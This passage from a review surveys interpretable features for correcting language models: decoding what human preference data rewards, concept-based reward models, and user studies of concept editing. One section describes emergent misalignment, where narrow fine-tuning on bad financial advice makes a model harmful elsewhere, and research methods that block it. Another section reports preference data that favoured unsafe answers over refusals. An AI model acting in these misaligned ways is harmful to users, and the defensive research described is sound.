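The test allowed the tools only to read the model. Steering the model, by lowering a feature and generating the answer again, would give more direct evidence, but Karvonen and colleagues excluded this because it comes close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Users wouldn't have that restriction, but when the suspected cause is visible in the prompt, editing the prompt is simpler. Steering could be more useful when no clean edit exists, for example when someone suspects that a model behaved differently because it recognised a test. The study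 can't show how well steering would work in such cases.

The researchers also trained models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. This substantially improved their predictions, to about the level of Opus. But a second model trained on the same records predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the improvement gave no evidence that a model can use information about its own internal workings when it explains itself.

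### Finding out what human feedback rewards

Features may be more useful for correcting a model's training data. After learning from large amounts of text, most language models are trained further on human preferences. People compare two answers and choose one, which is label feedback. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* proposes also asking people which features they prefer. Existing datasets usually lack this information.

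Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, try to recover the reasons from the choices:

1. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the system subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder learns 32 features from these differences, about four of which are active for any pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes what distinguishes the two answers. Another checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't fit.
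3. For each remaining feature, a regression estimates how it affects people's choices, allowing for the length of the answers.

The regression is

P(people prefer answer A) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

where σ here converts any number to a probability. A positive β means that people tend to choose the answer with more of the feature. The table shows some of the effects in three of the seven datasets.

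| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

In many LMArena comparisons, people had chosen an unsafe answer over a proper refusal of a harmful request. To correct this, Movva and colleagues found the 1,000 pairs of answers with the strongest refusal feature and reversed the preference in each. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers and can guide a language model's training. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its performance on other tests, such as mathematics, did not clearly decline.

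Of the language model experiments here, this one gained the most from a single judgement about a feature. One decision replaced 1,000 separate corrections, and the developer could see which examples it affected. But 46.2% is still a weak score, and the experiment didn't include training a chatbot with the improved reward model.

The sustainability result shows why someone should read the examples before rejecting a pattern. The annotators seemed to dislike answers that mentioned sustainability because it had little to do with the questions, so reversing the labels would have rewarded irrelevant remarks. Keeping the labels unchanged could teach a model to avoid the subject even when it matters, so a developer might need to add examples where it is relevant.

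On average, predictions from the features had an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained directly on the text. The researchers calculated that the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The rest of what predicts people's choices has no named feature that a developer could reject. To check the features, the researchers compared them with reasons that some annotators had written. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

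Some preferences need to be adjusted for individuals. Most people in the Community Alignment dataset preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning this preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions of their other choices by about 1.1%. The gain is small, but developers can personalise formatting this way without adapting the model to each user's politics.

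A language model can look for such patterns without an autoencoder. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a list of written principles. When Movva and colleagues compared their method with this one, theirs found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the unsafe ones in LMArena that Inverse Constitutional AI missed.

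### Reward models with named concepts

Instead of cleaning the data, developers can build the reward from concepts they can inspect. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies the design of a concept bottleneck model. One part of the model estimates how strongly an answer shows each concept, using scores from a language model as training labels. Another part chooses weights to suit the request:

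reward = w₁(request) × c₁ + w₂(request) × c₂ + …

For example, "brief" might have a weight of 2 when the user asks for a summary and 0.2 when they ask for a contract. A developer who thinks brevity counts for too much would have to specify which requests this applies to, since there is no single weight to lower.

Other designs take the concepts from a sparse autoencoder. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to label features based on the texts that activate them. Among the features associated with preferred answers, one responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another to structured analysis. *SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best distinguish preferred from rejected answers. Of the top ten features for a test of truthfulness, four concerned whether statements were correct, including one labeled "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another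 of the ten was labeled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling", which a developer might want to examine because joking is different from lying.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) objects that these autoencoders learn their features separately from the reward, so the features may have little to do with what people prefer. Their weights are also usually the same for every request. The concept bottleneck design avoids both problems, but someone has to choose its concepts beforehand.

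A readable reward still has to change the language model. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) connects the reward and the model more directly by training a small added component on preference data to steer the model's features. Developers can then see which features the training raised or lowered.

### Keeping an unwanted feature out of fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. A model that learns to give bad financial advice, for instance, may start giving harmful answers on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues, addresses such problems by removing an unwanted concept's direction from the model's internal numbers during training. In the example above, removing "baseball" would turn (2.5, 0.4) into (0, 0.4) at every training step, so the model couldn't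 learn to rely on that direction.

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses a milder constraint, which leaves features at their usual strength but penalises the model for strengthening the harmful ones. To find those features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare a normal model with one that has already become misaligned, then test the features that changed most by steering them. They select a feature if raising it makes the normal model misbehave and lowering it makes the misaligned model behave better. (They reverse the directions for features that weaken as a model becomes misaligned.) This test doesn't depend on the features' labels, so a misleading label can't cause the wrong choice.

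They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the normal model with an extra term:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, current strength − original strength)²

If a harmful feature's strength was 2 in the original model and is 5 now, the feature adds (5 − 2)² = 9 to the sum. If its strength has fallen to 1, it adds nothing.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and 5,900 training examples for each task. The researchers chose the features using the financial task and applied them to six kinds of training data. The model had to keep giving bad advice on the subject it was trained on without misbehaving elsewhere. At a high penalty, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%.

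When training went on for much longer, the misalignment could return. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence that it did so through other features or layers. Similarly, retraining image classifiers replaced their deleted background concepts with new ones. The method also needs a misaligned model for comparison, so it can only block a problem that someone has already seen.

### Wrong labels, missing features and different runs

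A plausible label is weak evidence of what a feature represents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite work in which automatic labelling produced sensible-sounding descriptions even for an untrained language model with random parameters. The best response is to test the label. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering does this, since steering with a feature labelled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. Movva and colleagues' check on new pairs is another test, but it shows only that the description fits the data, not that the feature influences anyone's choice.

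Features can also miss part of what the model computes. In the small example, the autoencoder left out the 0.4. Steering adds this remainder back, so the model keeps the information, but nobody can read or correct it. As with a residual channel, a correction to a named feature may conflict with information in the remainder. Larger autoencoders can reduce the remainder, but they also give people more features to search through.

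The most awkward objection is that the features depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting point. In one case, with about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down the model's activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

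Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that recur across training runs matter most to the model's predictions. They trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and counted how often a feature from one run had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, which differs from Paulo and Belrose's figure partly because the models and autoencoder sizes differ. Most features appeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Switching off recurring features damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often.

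The unstable features also tended to be less interesting to a user. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned parts of words 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often concerned phrases or broader meanings. Taken together, each run's unstable features covered much the same region of the model's internal space, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided that region differently.

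This matters for stored corrections. If a user lowers a feature and the developer later trains a new autoencoder, the new one may have no matching feature for the correction to act on. Gerasimov and colleagues built autoencoders mainly from features that recurred across runs, and after brief further training these reconstructed the model's numbers nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders. A system that offered users only these recurring features could carry more of their corrections over to the next version.

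## Does this kind of feedback help the people who give it?

Many of the corrections described so far came from programs or researchers. Corrections from ordinary users might have four kinds of benefit. Suppose a radiologist tells a model that it missed a bone spur. The model might do better with later patients. The radiologist and the model together might reach a better decision about this one. The radiologist might come to understand how the model works, or might only feel more in control of it.

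Each of these benefits needs separate evidence. Semantic Sanity's term buttons gave people a feeling of control without improving their feeds, whereas EluciDebug's users got a better classifier and also understood it better. A concept intervention can help with the current patient without helping with later ones.

### Feedback that pleased people before it had any effect

*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that separated the experience of giving feedback from its results by applying the feedback only after each experiment was over. Participants imagined having to sort their boss's email into hockey and baseball, and each reviewed 20 messages with a classifier's guesses. Half of them also saw the three most influential words highlighted in each message. A third of the participants gave no feedback, a third confirmed or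 corrected each guess, and a third typed three words per message that should count and chose the sport those words indicated. The first experiment had 180 participants and a poor classifier, trained on 16 messages. The second had another 180 and a better classifier, trained on 200.

With the poor classifier, explanations made people more frustrated, less trusting and less willing to use it. Giving feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. None of them had seen the classifier change, so better results can't explain this. People who saw explanations but could not respond were the least satisfied. But the effects of explanations and feedback were additive, so there is no evidence that being unable to respond made the explanations more annoying.

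With the better classifier, neither explanations nor feedback affected frustration. People trusted it less when they were asked for words without being shown the classifier's own than when they were neither asked for words nor shown any. Explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood this classifier, but the study didn't test their actual understanding.

Many people expected improvement even when they had done nothing to cause it. Of the 60 who gave the poor classifier no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly sort a message it had got wrong earlier. "It would take what it did wrong, learn from it", one person said.

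The researchers then applied each person's feedback and measured the classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Before feedback | After labels | After words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Better | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

In total, the words helped more than the labels, but each person supplied about 60 words and only 20 labels, so a word helped less than a label on average. Seeing explanations made almost no difference to how much the feedback helped, but it did affect which words people chose. With the better classifier, 52% of the words from people who saw explanations were among those the classifier already relied on most, compared with 40% from people who didn't.

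### Deciding with a model whose concepts can be edited

Making a good decision with a model's help is a different aim from improving a mail sorter. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on making decisions with a model's help, with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows in photographs. Everyone judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and never learned which answers were correct.

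The researchers assigned people to four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's answer. The third also saw six boxes, one for each concept, coloured blue if the model had detected it. The fourth could also click a box to switch the concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed. The concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone" for emails, and "white throat" and "striped chest" for sparrows.

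| Help | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Every kind of help was significantly better than none on emails, but only the two versions with concepts were significantly better on sparrows. Compared with no help, editable concepts multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.65 on emails and 1.98 on sparrows. Fixed concepts did about as well, at 1.75 and 1.85. Neither version was significantly better than the answer alone, which multiplied the odds by 1.44 and 1.42.

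In the sparrow experiment, the researchers excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed were in the group without the model's help. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the help look less useful than it was.

Bogani and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about editing, based on the people who used it. About a third of those who could edit concepts never did: 31 of 87 in the email experiment and 30 of 86 in the sparrow experiment. Excluding these 30 raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, which is just significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.049). But the groups being compared are then no longer randomly assigned, and people who choose to edit may also look more carefully at the bird. Bogani and colleagues accept this but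 doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email experiment. This is weak evidence, since extra care may help more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar kinds of email. Even the people who edited were not significantly more accurate than those who saw fixed concepts.

People tended to edit the model's mistakes. In the email experiment, they changed 22% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% and 5%. They were right about 88% of the sparrows when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. On emails, editing made no difference to their accuracy.

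Letting people correct a model's visible mistakes may also keep them from rejecting its right answers. When the model identified a sparrow correctly but misread some of its concepts, people who couldn't edit the concepts tended to reject the answer more often as the number of misread concepts rose. People who could edit them showed no such tendency. This finding was exploratory, and no bird had more than two misread concepts.

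The effects on people's feelings were small. People who could edit concepts were more confident about sparrows than those who had no help, but no more confident about emails. Overall trust in the model didn't differ between the versions. People who had edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the model could beat a novice, perhaps because they had noticed its mistakes.

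### Correcting the model or trying things out

People can click on a concept to correct it or to see what the model would do if the concept were different. The instructions in the sparrow and email experiments invited both. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two uses in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

The first study had 12 participants with expertise in dermatology, from trainees to consultants. Each classified ten pictures as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As a second opinion, they saw predictions from a model that was right about seven of the ten. The predictions came with 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). One of the two groups also saw heatmaps.

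In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack, all but the first with a model's advice. The researchers judged each move against a standard strategy, so luck didn't count. Half of the players had a model that was right 99% of the time in testing, and the other half had one that was right 81% of the time. Each half was split into four groups of 13, which saw the advice alone, with fixed concepts, with editable concepts, or with both editable concepts and heatmaps. The concepts described the cards, such as the total in the player's hand.

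Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if the person adjusted a concept only once and left it within 0.1 of either end of the slider. They counted every other change as exploration.

| Study | Corrections | Explorations | Changes that altered the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 48 | 45 | 14 |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 11 | 73 | 13 |
| Blackjack, less accurate model | 72 | 87 | 16 |

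The rule is crude. A doctor who is fairly sure of a finding might set it to 0.8, which would count as exploration, and a player who is only testing the model might push a slider to the end just once, which would count as a correction. But the rule seems to capture a real difference, because corrections were much rarer with the accurate model. People also changed fewer concepts as they went on, except where the less accurate blackjack model had misread the cards.

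Changing concepts didn't clearly lead to better decisions. The dermatology participants who changed any concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who changed none were right 78.0% of the time. With 12 people, the study could have detected only a very large difference. In blackjack, seeing fixed concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with the accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the other model. Players who also changed concepts did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

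People's changes usually made the model's concept values more accurate or left them about as accurate. The model's answers mostly didn't improve, except in the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest that people and models rely on different concepts. For example, a dermatologist may correct a finding that matters a lot in the clinic but has little weight in the model. That would also explain why only 14 of the 93 changes to skin concepts altered the answer.

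The study used agreement with the model as a measure of trust. The dermatology participants agreed with it on 82% of the pictures whose concepts they left alone, although it was right about only 70% of the pictures in the study. Where they changed a concept, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust a model the right amount. But people probably change concepts when they already disagree with the model, so the disagreement may have come first.

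In blackjack, players agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (87% compared with 77%). But the measure counted agreement with any answer the model gave along the way, so every change gave players another chance to agree. A player who wanted to stand could also keep moving the sliders until the model recommended standing. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that players made better decisions. Furby and colleagues also warn that people without expertise may come to trust a model too much.

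### When the model influences its own teacher

Over-reliance can do lasting damage when people's answers become training data, because someone who defers to the model trains it on its own mistakes. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) describes an experiment on this, which first appeared in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020). The model chose which cases to ask about, and participants judged whether the person in each case earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation.

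One group saw only the details of each case. A second also saw the model's guess and could accept or reject it. A third saw the guess and a chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Comparing the second and third groups therefore isolates the effect of the explanation. Everyone labelled 20 cases for an early model, which began with two examples and was barely better than chance, and 20 for a model that had already learned from 200 more examples.

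The explanations helped people adjust their trust to the quality of the model. This fits the email-sorting experiments, where explanations lowered trust in the poor classifier. The explanations also prompted richer feedback than labels alone, but they took more mental effort and could bias people's judgments towards the model's. This bias is especially harmful in active learning, which selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain and therefore least reliable. How people responded depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy thinking hard. Ghai criticises active learning research for assuming that people who supply labels never make mistakes.

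### What people want from an explanation

Participants in an experiment give feedback because the researchers ask for it. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 people who already used Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They showed the users three real identifications with mock-ups of four kinds of explanation, and asked how they would use the explanations.

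The bird app's users mostly wanted explanations for their own benefit. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds better, seven would use the explanations to decide when to trust the app, and four would use them to give it better photographs or recordings. Only three mentioned giving feedback to the developers, and all three had a strong background in AI. These are intentions, though, and the app had no buttons for correcting a concept. More people might correct concepts if it had them.

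Some participants were already correcting the app in another way, by changing the photos they uploaded. One chose side views of the bird and increased the contrast of dark pictures. Such changes need no shared vocabulary, but people have to know what went wrong to choose the right one. Participants complained that heatmaps and similar photographs wouldn't help them work this out. They preferred explanations that referred to parts of the bird, including named concepts, because these resembled how people explain an identification.

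In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked more broadly what people do with explanations. They interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary systems that recommended drug doses or computer science courses, then identified 60 kinds of action and counted how often people described them. Changes in a person's own thinking, such as trusting the system more or comparing its output with other knowledge, came up 2,190 times. Actions outside the system, such as calling a pharmacist, came up 270 times, and uses of the system itself came up only 200 times. The last figure may be low because the mock-up screens didn't respond to clicks, but counting only clicks would probably still miss most of what people do with an explanation.

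The participants also treated the model, its explanation and the rest of the interface as one "system", which makes their feedback easy to misread. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a welfare worker who complains that a system doesn't fit the way they identify children at risk. The worker may mean that it gives them no way to change a decision, while the developers assume that the model uses the wrong variables and start retraining it. Researchers face the same problem with questionnaires. Bogani and colleagues point out that theirs couldn't separate trust in the detected concepts from trust in the final answer.

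Developers therefore can't expect users to report whether a fault lies in the model or only in a post-hoc explanation of it, and have to find that out themselves. The doctors and teachers did want to know what would happen after they reported a problem, and how soon. One teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to update, because students need their course placements now.

### Why don't corrections help more?

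The simplest explanation is that people make too few corrections. About a third of the people in the sparrow and email experiments changed nothing, as did 29 of the 52 blackjack players who could edit concepts. When Smith-Renner's team required feedback on every message, the poor classifier improved considerably, but a better model is a different benefit from helping the people who correct it. None of the concept experiments randomly assigned some people to make more corrections than others, so they can't show what would have happened if the people who changed nothing had made corrections.

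People may also have made mistaken corrections. Each person who could edit concepts in the sparrow and email experiments saw 60 boxes, six for each of ten items. The precision and recall that Bogani and colleagues report imply that the model misread about 10% of the concepts in its test emails and about 39% of those in its test photographs of the two sparrows. If the same rates held for the items people saw, an average person's results would be roughly as follows.

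| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts the model got wrong | 6 | 23 |
| Wrong concepts the person changed | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| Right concepts the person changed | 4.9 | 1.9 |

On emails, people would have changed nearly four right concepts for every wrong one, but on sparrows, most of their changes would have been real corrections. The items were not a random sample, but the totals are close to the recorded averages of 6.9 changes per person for emails and 9.6 for sparrows. People probably changed some right concepts to explore and later undid those changes, which the study doesn't separate from mistakes. The skin study is a clearer test because people's changes generally left the concepts at least as accurate as before. The answers still didn't improve, so mistaken corrections can't be the main reason.

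Editing may have seemed more useful for sparrows than for emails because the terms for emails were too vague to act on. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and at first agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows but only 74% for emails. It is easier to see whether a chest has stripes than to decide whether an email has an "operational tone". But people were also more familiar with emails than with sparrows, and were often highly confident about the emails without help. To isolate the effect of vague terms, researchers would have to offer different terms for the same emails.

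The two tasks also differed in how much perfect corrections could improve the model. When the researchers gave the sparrow model the true value of every concept, its accuracy on the test photographs rose from 81% to 100%. The same change raised the email model's accuracy only from 92.3% to about 93%, because its concepts left out too much of what separates fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. This difference may explain the results just as well as vagueness or familiarity does.

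Reliance on a persuasive explanation is easier to isolate, because some people saw the model's answer without the concepts. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. The concepts therefore helped people resist wrong answers about emails, but they didn't help with sparrows. The reported averages imply that people without help were right about roughly 69% of the sparrows the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer and 50% for those who also saw fixed concepts. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they suggest that most of the harm came from the answer. In Ghai's experiment, the explanations seem to have made people more inclined to accept the model's guess, so the effect probably depends on the task and the form of the explanation.

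Finally, simulated users may have set expectations too high. A program that corrected every sparrow concept would have got a perfect score, while people with the same buttons got 83%. The perfect score depends partly on the dataset's idealised labels, but simulated users also catch every error and introduce none. In the rough calculation for sparrows, people left about 15 wrong concepts unchanged and changed only about two right ones, so missed corrections seem to account for more of the gap than mistaken ones, at least for that task.
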